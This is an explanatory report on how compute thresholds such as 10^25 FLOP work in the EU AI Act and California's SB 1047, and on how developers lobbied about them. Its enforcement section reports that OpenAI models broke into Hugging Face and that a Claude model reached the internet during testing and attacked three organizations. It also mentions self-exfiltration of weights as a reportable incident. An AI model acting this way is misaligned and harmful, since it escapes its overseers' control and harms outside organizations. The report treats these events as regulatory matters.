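OpenAI's main documented contribution was an earlier white paper about a different proposal, written for EU officials in 2022. OpenAI worried that the Act would treat all its general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. It said that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not high-risk by itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. The draft exempted providers that ruled out such uses in their instructions, unless they had reason to expect misuse. OpenAI pointed out that this gave companies a reason not to look for misuse. It suggested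 exempting providers that ruled out high-risk uses, periodically assessed how people might misuse the system, and took reasonable steps to prevent misuse.

*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) contrasted OpenAI's lobbying with its public calls for stronger rules. The contrast is weaker on thresholds. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders wanted licenses for models above a high capability threshold and an exemption for models below it, and GPT-3 was no longer near the frontier. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens. That took roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a thirtieth of the threshold the EU eventually set. A compute threshold would therefore have kept GPT-3 out of the heaviest tier, which is close to what OpenAI had asked for. OpenAI has no known statement on the threshold from while the EU was negotiating it.

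There is little evidence of Microsoft's position. According to *OpenAI Opposes Strict AI Rules*, the description of a short online video, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google argued that strict requirements should apply only to companies using AI for high-risk purposes. If that is accurate, Microsoft's position in Brussels differed from its May 2023 blueprint, which proposed licenses for highly capable models. Meta and Anthropic have no known statements on the proposed threshold.

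Governments came closest to removing the tier. In a joint paper circulated on November 18, France, Germany and Italy argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI and not in the technology. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports that they wanted a code of conduct for foundation models, with no sanctions at first. Euractiv (2023) called this "mandatory self-regulation". According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, companies of any size could choose whether to sign, and the commitments would then bind those that did. TIME reports that the three governments also disavowed the two-tier compromise and called for fewer "unnecessary administrative burdens".

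The three governments did not want the Act to set rules for foundation models of any size, so no threshold would have satisfied them. Their position also differed from that of at least one local developer, Aleph Alpha, which had just asked for independent audits of closed models.

### Better algorithms and the meaning of 10^25

Google's case against compute, which Sara Hooker of Cohere later extended, has three premises and a conclusion:

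1. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability.
2. Models trained with equal compute can be unequally safe.
3. Small models can be dangerous.
4. Therefore, compute should not trigger legal duties.

There is good evidence that developers need less compute over time to get the same result. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) tracked a public leaderboard of open models, where the best scores among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from an average of about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. Aya 23 8B easily beat BLOOM 176B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. Hooker attributes such gains to cleaner data, better fine-tuning and training on the outputs of stronger models.

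These comparisons use parameter counts, but the EU's threshold is set in training operations. By the formula 6 × N × D, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, while training one with 176 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens takes about 4 × 10^23. So a small model can outperform a large one partly because its developer used more compute to train it. Google's examples of LLaMA and Mistral 7B have the same weakness. Google also cited LoRA, which fine-tunes an existing model with fewer resources but does not reduce the compute for the original training run.

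Newer designs have continued the trend. The law firm Cravath's article *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists mixtures of experts, structured state space models (which calculate on combined "states" instead of individual tokens) and hierarchical reasoning models, which did well on complex reasoning tasks with fewer parameters.

If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2024 would take only 1.25 × 10^24 in 2027, so a model could have it and fall well below the EU's fixed threshold. Over the same three years, fourfold annual growth would take the largest training runs from 10^25 to 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The threshold would then miss some models as capable as those it originally covered and include many that were no longer near the frontier. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and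 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a central estimate of 165.

Heim and Koessler recognize that regulators would have to lower the threshold as algorithms improve if they want to keep covering the same capabilities, but raise it if they want to avoid burdening a growing number of smaller developers. Most later proposals were to raise it.

Frontier developers also use better algorithms, and they combine them with more compute than anyone else has. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* concedes that small models sometimes beat larger ones, but points out that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. As algorithms improve, 10^25 FLOP can produce a more capable model, so any fixed threshold goes out of date. But at any given time, ranking models by compute still gives regulators a fair idea of which are the most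 capable.

### Equal compute, unequal safety

Hooker gives nearly the same example as Google, in which two models have the same FLOP count but only one developer has trained its model to be safe. A compute threshold treats the two models alike, although the safety-trained one poses a far lower risk.

This is true, but it matters less if the duty is to test. In Google's version, the safer developer already tests its model before and after release, so a legal duty to do so would mainly add paperwork. The duty would change the careless developer's behavior. Outsiders could not tell which model was safer without some kind of test, and a threshold that made both developers test would reveal the difference.

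Safety training can also be temporary. Google acknowledges in its paper that some ways of releasing a model let users remove its safety filters. Fine-tuning costs little compared with pre-training, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, so someone with access to the weights could afford to undo the original developer's safety training. The model would keep its underlying capabilities, which compute roughly tracks.

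The example is a stronger objection to heavier duties, because it would be unreasonable to require both developers to take the same costly precautions if tests showed that one model was harmless. The EU Act does require developers of models covered by its compute presumption to reduce risk and secure the model, which on its face goes beyond testing. Heim and Koessler suggest reading those duties flexibly, with the code of practice setting different precautions based on evaluation results.

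### Small models, distillation and reasoning

Some harms have little to do with scale. Hooker points out that models far below 10^25 FLOP already produce toxic output and leak private data. A general compute threshold does not address these harms, but the Act also has copyright and documentation duties for all general-purpose models and separate rules for high-risk uses. Heim and Koessler would have most AI requirements apply regardless of compute.

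Compute thresholds are harder to apply to specialized biology models. Hooker found that the American order's lower threshold for them worked badly. One model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded it sixfold without appearing more dangerous than earlier ones. A developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set, since the order covered only models trained "primarily" on such data. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense in biology at all, because data quality matters more there and researchers have not established scaling laws for many of the tools.

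Distillation is a more general problem. A developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the student gains much of the teacher's ability for a fraction of the compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that this could keep a capable model below a legal threshold. The EU's guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher from the student's total. A company that makes both models already has duties for the teacher, but if a second company distills the first company's model, the compute threshold may not identify the student.

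Reasoning models also weaken the link. OpenAI released the first of its o1 models in September 2024, a few months after Hooker's essay and the paper by Heim and Koessler. Such models work through a problem at length before answering, and they often do better when they use more compute at that stage, which a training-compute threshold does not count. Dean Ball, whose later proposal to regulate companies instead of models appears above, discussed the problem in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. He had considered thresholds a plausible first draft for getting the leading laboratories to talk to the government, but probably ineffective for any rule that imposed real costs on developers.

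Before o1, researchers had tried to measure how much improvements after pre-training could raise a model's capabilities. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements are equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute. At the upper end, a model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP could perform like an unimproved one trained with 10^25. They propose a safety margin of about a factor of ten, so regulators worried about the capabilities of a 10^25 model would set the threshold at 10^24. That threshold would also cover many more developers.

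They did not expect these techniques to let small models overtake several generations of larger ones, partly because some techniques work better on large models. They also expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. Reasoning models suggest they were too confident that it would be gradual. Pre-training still matters, since a developer can apply the same methods to a larger model, but a regulator can now infer less about what a model can do from its training compute alone than in early 2024.

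### Compute as a filter

Even if all three premises are true, they rule out compute as a trigger for legal duties only if such a trigger must measure risk accurately, and Heim and Koessler argue that it need not.

They agree that compute is a very crude proxy. Compute is linked to prediction error, prediction error to capability, and capability to risk, but each link is loose. Some abilities appear suddenly as models scale, and performance on a few tasks gets worse before it improves. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. For example, if each of the three links had a correlation of 0.8 and the errors were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. That would be too low to tell reliably which of two models is more dangerous, but it would still help in choosing which models to examine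 first.

They therefore propose using compute as an initial filter to determine which developers must notify the regulator and test their models. The test results would then determine which precautions are necessary. They compare this with American environmental rules, under which officials carry out a full risk assessment only if the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level.

A filter of this kind has to work early and cheaply, which is why they do not use a more accurate measure for the first step. Their comparison of the main candidates comes to this:

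| | Training compute | Capability tests | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to risk | Crude | Closer, but imperfect | Depends on the performance measure used |
| Ease of measurement | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Known before training | Yes, as an estimate | No, forecasts are unreliable | No, forecasts are unreliable |
| Ease of evasion | Hard without losing capability | Easier, since a developer can choose favorable tests | Depends on the performance measure used |
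| Outside checks | Possible without company secrets | Require more access to the model | May require company secrets |

The main problem with Google's proposal, as this comparison shows, is that if performance determines scope, somebody has to test every plausible model to find out which developers have a duty to test. The crash-test analogy has the same problem, because a regulator must decide which vehicles need a crash test before anyone runs one, and it can reasonably use something as simple as weight. Google was right that test results are better evidence of risk than a FLOP count, but they are more useful for deciding what a developer must do after testing than for deciding who must test.

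### Hooker's case for a moving threshold

Treating the threshold as a filter does not fully answer one of Hooker's objections, because a filter also needs a cutoff, and no government had given a scientific reason for 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Scaling laws predict how well a model will guess the next piece of text, but they are much less reliable for particular abilities. Code generation improves fairly predictably with compute, while other skills improve erratically. Many published scaling laws are also based on fewer than 100 models. If nobody can say what ability appears at 10^25 FLOP, a threshold there may cover too many models or too few.

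Hooker recommends a threshold that adjusts automatically each year. Regulators would rank models on an index that combined compute with measures such as performance on tests of biological knowledge, and give the top 5 to 10 percent extra scrutiny. The EU already uses a relative poverty line, 60 percent of median income, which rises as people earn more.

Cohere shared the concern, warning in its policy paper *The Limits of Thresholds* that badly drawn thresholds could overwhelm regulators and leave developers no room to innovate. The company had a commercial interest in the question because it builds multilingual models. Hooker argues that a single threshold penalizes such models because each added language tends to require more compute.

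A relative threshold would not go out of date as a fixed number does, but a developer could not know whether its model was in the top 10 percent until others had released theirs and someone had tested them all. Regulators would therefore lose the early warning that makes compute attractive as a measure. The rule would also select the same share of models each year, whether none or most of them were dangerous. Heim and Koessler discuss a simpler version, a threshold set at a tenth of the compute of the largest known model. This threshold would rise as the largest models grew, and a developer could estimate its position before training if companies disclosed their compute totals.

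Both sides agree that compute alone should not determine what precautions a developer must take, and both expect any fixed threshold to become outdated. They disagree about whether compute alone is good enough for the initial selection of models. Heim and Koessler say it was the best tool available in 2024, and they criticize Hooker for misdescribing the laws that use it. For example, two models with the same FLOP count can receive different final risk ratings in the EU, because either provider may contest the EU's presumption.

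The proxy argument is therefore much stronger against using compute to measure risk than against using it as a filter. Google showed that a FLOP count cannot measure how dangerous a model is, and later evidence has strengthened that point, but Google did not show that regulators cannot use the count to decide who has to run tests. Since 2024, distillation and reasoning models have made the filter less complete, because more capable models can now fall below any given threshold. To address this, the Act lets the Commission designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, but the Commission first has to find out that the model exists, and the developer has no duty to report it.

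## How developers responded once the EU threshold applied, 2025 to 2026

The AI Act's duties for systemic-risk models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Most large developers signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Meta refused, but did not cite the compute threshold among its reasons. Microsoft is the only major developer known to have asked for a higher threshold, 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^25.

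### The July 2025 guidelines

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) came out two weeks before the duties began. The Commission bases its enforcement on them, but they are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

As a general rule, the guidelines count all computation that adds to a model's abilities. But a developer can leave out the compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data, since such data may look just like other public text. It can also leave out the compute used to train reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. A developer that merges several models or starts from existing weights must count the compute used to train them. Every operation counts equally, including those done in less precise arithmetic.

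Private synthetic data can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a developer uses a model with 400 billion parameters to write 10 trillion tokens of text. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the text costs:

2 × (400 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 8 × 10^24 FLOP

The developer keeps a tenth of the text, adds 14 trillion tokens from elsewhere, and trains a model with 70 billion parameters on the result:

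6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Neither figure exceeds 10^25, but the total of 1.43 × 10^25 does.

According to Pinsent Masons' *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI*, the draft rule treated a company that modified someone else's model as a provider if the modification used more than a third of 10^22 FLOP, whatever the size of the original model. The final rule set the limit at a third of the original model's training compute, which for Llama 3.1 405B is nearly 4,000 times higher than the draft limit. The Commission reasoned that the same change takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat large and small models unequally.

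If a company modifies a model whose original training compute it does not know and cannot estimate, the cutoff for its modification is a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. This is stricter than the normal rule for any model above 10^25 FLOP, so a company can take on duties because the original developer did not disclose its compute. Those duties include notifying the Commission and managing the modified model's systemic risks. In 2025 the Commission thought few modifications were large enough to qualify.

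### Notice and rebuttal in practice

Developers have to estimate a model's total compute before the main pre-training run starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, they have two weeks to send the Commission the figure, to two significant digits, and explain how they reached it. If it doesn't, they must keep monitoring the total, because later fine-tuning could push the model over the threshold.

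A provider that wants to rebut the presumption has to show that its model does not match the most advanced ones. It can use benchmark results or, for an unfinished model, forecasts. The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. It does not accept safeguards as grounds for rebuttal, because it considers that a model with good safeguards still has risks that need managing. In 2023, Google gave the example of two models with equal compute, only one of which had a careful developer. Under the guidelines, the careful developer's precautions would count toward its duty to reduce risk but would not remove its model from the systemic-risk class.

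The Commission does not define "the most advanced models" by a fixed level of capability. As those models improve, a new model at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP has a better case for rebuttal each year, even if the threshold stays the same. Rebuttal can therefore partly substitute for updating the threshold, but only one model at a time, and the provider has to supply the evidence. If the Commission accepts the provider's case, the duties end only when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

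### What Microsoft asked for

The Commission consulted on the draft from April 22 to May 22, 2025, asking, among other things, whether training compute was the best available measure of a model's generality and capabilities. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, answers this question and several others. The register entry, Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), names Microsoft Deutschland, Microsoft's German subsidiary, as the company behind it. Microsoft sent the paper to the German economy ministry on June 23, a month after the consultation closed. It reads like a consultation response, but the entry does not show whether the Commission also received it.

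Microsoft accepted compute as a trigger for the time being. It considered capability tests the best measure, but thought benchmarks were not yet standardized enough to provide legal certainty. Of the simpler measures, it preferred compute to the amount of training data, because the quality of data matters more than the volume, and to the amount invested, which is even less closely related to capability. Its 2023 blueprint took a similar view.

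Microsoft objected that the 10^25 FLOP threshold covered less capable models than legislators had intended. It wanted the Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26 by delegated act, ideally before August 2, 2025.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 would have removed most of the known models from the presumption. The three models that Epoch AI listed above 10^26 in May 2026 all came from xAI and OpenAI, so the higher threshold would have covered no listed model from Google, Anthropic, Meta or Microsoft itself. Microsoft was right that 10^25 no longer marked the frontier, but a tenfold increase would have excluded several companies that were at the frontier.

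Microsoft also wanted developers to stop counting the compute used to generate synthetic data. It argued that a whole synthetic dataset rarely ends up in the final training text and that nobody can work out how much compute went into the part that does. The final guidelines avoid that calculation by counting the compute for all the synthetic data a developer generated. This raises the total, and a developer that uses one private dataset for several models would apparently have to count that dataset's compute towards each of them.

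Another objection concerned models that start just below the threshold. Under the draft, a company that modified a model could become the provider of a systemic-risk model if the original training and the modification together exceeded 10^25 FLOP. Microsoft pointed out that a small firm could cross the threshold with a trivial change, and that companies might avoid minor safety improvements to stay below it. The section on modifiers in the final version does not include this scenario. It is not entirely clear that the rule is gone, because the counting rules still include the compute used to produce any existing weights.

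The remaining requests concerned the duties. Microsoft wanted extra time to implement the code of practice and no obligation to update a model's documentation after every minor fine-tune. It also wanted an easier route for models derived from one that had already been through the code's safety process. The third draft of the code exempted such a model from a second round of safety work if, among other conditions, it scored no higher than the original on any leading test of general capability. Microsoft thought it should be enough for the model to score no higher in a majority of the relevant categories. That would make the exemption less sensitive to a single odd result, but a model could improve considerably at scientific reasoning, for instance, and still meet this condition.

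OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have no known submissions on the draft guidelines.

### Who signed the code of practice

Independent experts drafted the code, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter is for providers of systemic-risk models. The compute threshold therefore largely determines which companies need the safety and security chapter.

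*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, Amazon and Cohere among its signatories. Aleph Alpha also signed, although in 2023 it had opposed any compute threshold. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

Signing the code gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies. The Commission then focuses on whether the company follows the code, and may consider its commitments when setting a fine. Signatories to the safety chapter also send their safety frameworks and a report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models.

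Several companies were unenthusiastic. Microsoft's Brad Smith told Reuters that the company would probably sign but needed to read the documents first (reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). Google announced on July 30 that it would sign, but Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, said the final code was an improvement that could still slow AI development in Europe. He objected to departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals, and requirements that might expose trade secrets (Euronews, 2025). Google had also raised concerns about trade secrets in 2023, when it opposed mandatory outside testing, but these reservations did not include its earlier complaint about compute.

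xAI was blunter. It said that one portion of the Act and the code promoted safety, but called other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The chapter it accepted is the one that depends on the systemic-risk classification, and the two it rejected apply to general-purpose models of any size. Of all the signatories, xAI therefore gives the clearest sign that a company could accept the duties above the threshold while disliking the rest of the regime.

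### Meta's refusal

Meta announced on July 18, 2025, the day the guidelines came out, that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025). He also said Meta shared other businesses' concerns about over-reach.

These objections are to the duties, specifically as the code sets them out. Kaplan did not argue that compute was a poor measure of risk or that 10^25 was too low. Kaplan's claim that the code exceeded the Act implies that the Act was the proper standard, at least for comparison, although Kaplan also said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI".

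Meta still has to comply with the Act, even though it refused to sign the code. Companies that don't sign have to explain to the AI Office how they comply by other means, for example by comparing their own measures with the code's. The guidelines warn that these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the Office will know less about what they are doing. xAI is in the same position on transparency and copyright.

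The threshold matters a good deal to Meta because the company releases model weights publicly. The Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. Llama 3.1 405B is well above the threshold, so releasing its weights would not exempt it from those duties. Meta released that model in 2024, and the Act gives providers of models already on the EU market before August 2025 until August 2, 2027 to comply, but allows no such delay for newer models.

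Meta's license may disqualify even its smaller models from the open-source exemption. Microsoft asked the Commission to clarify that restrictive licenses do not qualify, and named Llama 4's as an example. The final guidelines do not name any company's license, but they exclude licenses that limit use above a certain number of users.

### Whether to raise the threshold

In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments were urging the Commission to update the threshold. By May, Epoch AI had listed about 18 models above 10^25 FLOP.

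In 2025, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier already wanted the threshold to change over time and to be supplemented with benchmarks, according to *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* by the law firm Pinsent Masons. He said that large numbers of models were probably above the threshold, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown that companies could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. Pinsent Masons noted that the growing number of models favors a higher threshold, while DeepSeek's efficiency favors a lower one. Heim and Koessler had described the same dilemma.

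This may help explain why the Commission has not acted. Legislators amended the Act in 2026, according to the updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), but Article 51 of the official text of July 27 still set the threshold at 10^25.

If the threshold rose to 10^26, the Commission could still designate smaller models individually, but it would have to find each one and justify the designation, and the duties would begin only when it informed the provider. This would move work from developers to the Commission for every capable model between the current threshold and the new one.

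Keeping the threshold at 10^25 also gives the Commission more work, because it has to supervise more providers and rule on any rebuttals. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. Kumar and Manning's central forecast is that 165 models will be above the threshold by the end of 2028, which would be more than four for each of the unit's current employees. An intermediate threshold, or a benchmark that quickly exempted older designs, would reduce this work without excluding most frontier developers.

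The companies have said surprisingly little about any of this in public:

| Developer | Code of practice | Known position on the EU's 10^25 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Signed | Raise it to 10^26 and add an optional capability test |
| Google | Signed | Opposed a compute trigger in 2023, with no known statement since |
| Anthropic | Signed | None on the EU threshold, but chose 10^25 for its own proposal for American law |
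| OpenAI | Signed | None known |
| Mistral | Signed | None known |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | None known |
| Meta | Refused | None known |

A developer well above 10^26 gains nothing from Microsoft's proposal, because its largest models would remain covered. The proposal would mainly help companies with models between the two thresholds. This may partly explain why the other developers have been silent on it, though none of them has given a reason.

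### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, allowing it to demand information, evaluate models itself, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

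The first cases arose from events that summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of Euronews reporting, quotes the Commission's Henna Virkkunen as saying that the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

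Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission was scrutinizing both companies even though they had signed the code.

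People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as failures of risk assessment. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risk applies only to systemic-risk models. A company whose model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP and had not been designated by the Commission would not have that duty, even if its agent had done the same thing.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Read literally, this exclusion means that a developer has no systemic-risk duties for an unreleased model, however much compute went into it and whatever it does in a test.

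Other parts of the Act make that reading hard to defend. Developers must notify the Commission about a large model before they finish training it, which would be odd if the Act did not apply until release. According to the Act's recitals, the explanatory text before its articles, providers should manage systemic risk over a model's whole lifecycle. The guidelines start that lifecycle at the main pre-training run and count every later version by the same developer as part of the same model. The exemption would therefore be harder to invoke if either company was testing a version of a model it already sold in Europe. The guidelines also treat a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work essential to a product it sells.

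The duty to report serious incidents is less clear. The AI Office interprets it to include serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", such as a model copying its own weights out of the company. This wording fits an attack on a developer better than an attack by a developer's model on somebody else. An attack by a model might still qualify if it caused one of the harms the Act lists for serious incidents.

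If the exemption does cover internal testing, a compute threshold loses part of its advantage over a capability test. The Commission would still receive an early notice, but the developer would have no duty to control the model's risks until release, by which time capability tests could also identify the model. The Commission's interpretation supports earlier duties, but its guidelines are not binding, and a company it fined could ask the Court of Justice to decide.

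## California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to write and follow safety plans, pay for outside audits and face lawsuits if they took too little care to prevent a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic first asked for major changes and then cautiously favored the amended version. Almost all of the companies' known objections were to the duties, the liability or California's role rather than the compute threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom criticized the threshold at length when he vetoed the bill.

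### How the definition of a covered model changed

The bill initially defined covered models by compute and performance. Under the March 20 version, a model was covered if its developer had trained it with more than 10^26 operations, the figure in the federal executive order, or if it could reasonably be expected to perform about as well as such a model on common benchmarks (California Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024). This version had no cost test.

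The performance clause could have covered much cheaper models over time. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, matching a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations would cost about $9 million by 2027, at Heim and Koessler's prices. So critics who said the bill would reach smaller and smaller companies had a reasonable case against this version.

By June, Wiener had dropped the performance clause and added a cost test, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). Legislators amended the bill several more times, the last on August 22 (LegiScan, *Bill Texts*, 2024).

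| Version | New models | Fine-tuned versions of covered models | Who could update the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance | No separate threshold | No agency |
| June 2024 | More than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | A new Frontier Model Division, from 2027, for compute only |
| Final | More than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and a compute cost above $10 million | The state's Government Operations Agency, from 2027, for compute only |

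The fine-tuning threshold determined who was responsible for a modified model. Under the June version, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became the developer of a new covered model. If it used fewer, the original developer stayed responsible.

The Assembly committee doubted that original developers could bear this responsibility. OpenAI said a model's behavior began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. The committee estimated these at 200,000 tokens, about one 65-millionth of the 13 trillion that leaked figures suggested OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. The bill's threshold was 30 percent of the compute in a 10^26-operation training run, so a customer could change a model's behavior considerably and still leave the original developer responsible for the result.

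The final version made this less clear. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a "covered model derivative" if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded every copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million, including one whose safety training a user had removed for a few thousand dollars. A court might have rejected that reading, because the bill also required developers to explain how their tests addressed later modifications.

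### Whether the bill would have reached ever smaller companies

To apply the cost test, a developer would have multiplied the chip-hours of a training run by the average cloud price when training began. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 percent of the rated speed of an Nvidia H100. A run of 10^26 operations then takes:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

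At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $139 million, so the bill would have covered any model above 10^26 operations. At $1, the same run costs $69 million and the model falls outside the bill. The two tests coincide at $1.44:

| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Compute a model had to exceed |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | 10^26 |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.44 × 10^26 |
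| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.88 × 10^26 |

As computing became cheaper, through either lower hourly prices or faster chips at the same price, a developer would have needed to use more of it to be covered by the bill.

The best-known claims that the bill threatened small companies came from investors. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on August 2 that the bill would hinder investment and create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles". Lovely (2024) wrote in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that the firm presented itself as the defender of "little tech" and of start-ups "just getting off the ground". Lovely replied that a start-up able to pay for a $100 million training run could also afford basic safety practices.

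Lovely was right to reject the claim that the bill would reach ever smaller companies, at least once Wiener had added the cost test and removed the performance clause. Even if the Government Operations Agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, the bill would have covered a model only if its training used more than $100 million of computing. The agency could not change that amount, which would have risen with inflation. More companies might have crossed it as investment in AI grew, but none could have done so with a small training budget.

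At $2 per chip-hour, reaching the bill's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $42 million, well above the separate $10 million test. The fine-tuning rule also applied only to models that were already covered. A start-up could have fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 405B without triggering it, because Meta had trained that model with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, too few for it to be covered.

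*Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, a coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, made a better objection to the definition. It objected that the bill tied coverage to "average market prices of cloud compute" and let an agency revise the definition under vague guidance. A 10^26 run would cost $90 million at $1.30 per chip-hour and $111 million at $1.60, so two reasonable price estimates could put the same model on opposite sides of the $100 million threshold. The bill would have accepted a developer's own reasonable assessment, which would have helped honest companies but also rewarded low estimates. This problem was limited to companies spending close to $100 million on a single model.

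Falling prices created a bigger problem for safety, because if the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations dropped below $100 million, the bill would not cover the resulting model, however dangerous it was. The Assembly committee recognized that the legislature might then have to change the cost test.

### The duties behind the threshold

SB 1047's duties were much heavier than the executive order's reporting requirements. The final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for severe risks and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish a copy, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety,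 and give the state attorney general the unredacted version on request.

Before using the model for anything beyond training and testing, or releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm" and take reasonable care to add safeguards. Critical harm included:

- Mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
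- The same level of harm from a model acting with little human supervision, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- Other grave harms of similar severity

The bill would have barred developers from releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

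From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance each year. The developer would also have had to send the attorney general an annual compliance statement and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Companies that ran large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing to train a covered model, and be able to shut down that customer's work.

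The March version was stricter about what developers needed to know in advance. Before training a model, a developer had to determine whether it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities and, if so, certify that under penalty of perjury. Otherwise, it had to apply safeguards until it could rule them out. The June version required "reasonable assurance" against critical harm, and the final version required "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law.

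The attorney general could have sought a civil penalty for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, up to 10 percent of the model's training compute cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a $139 million training run, the maximum penalties would have been about $14 million and $42 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages, or asked a court for an injunction before any harm occurred. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with competitors' protocols.

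### Whether California should regulate frontier models

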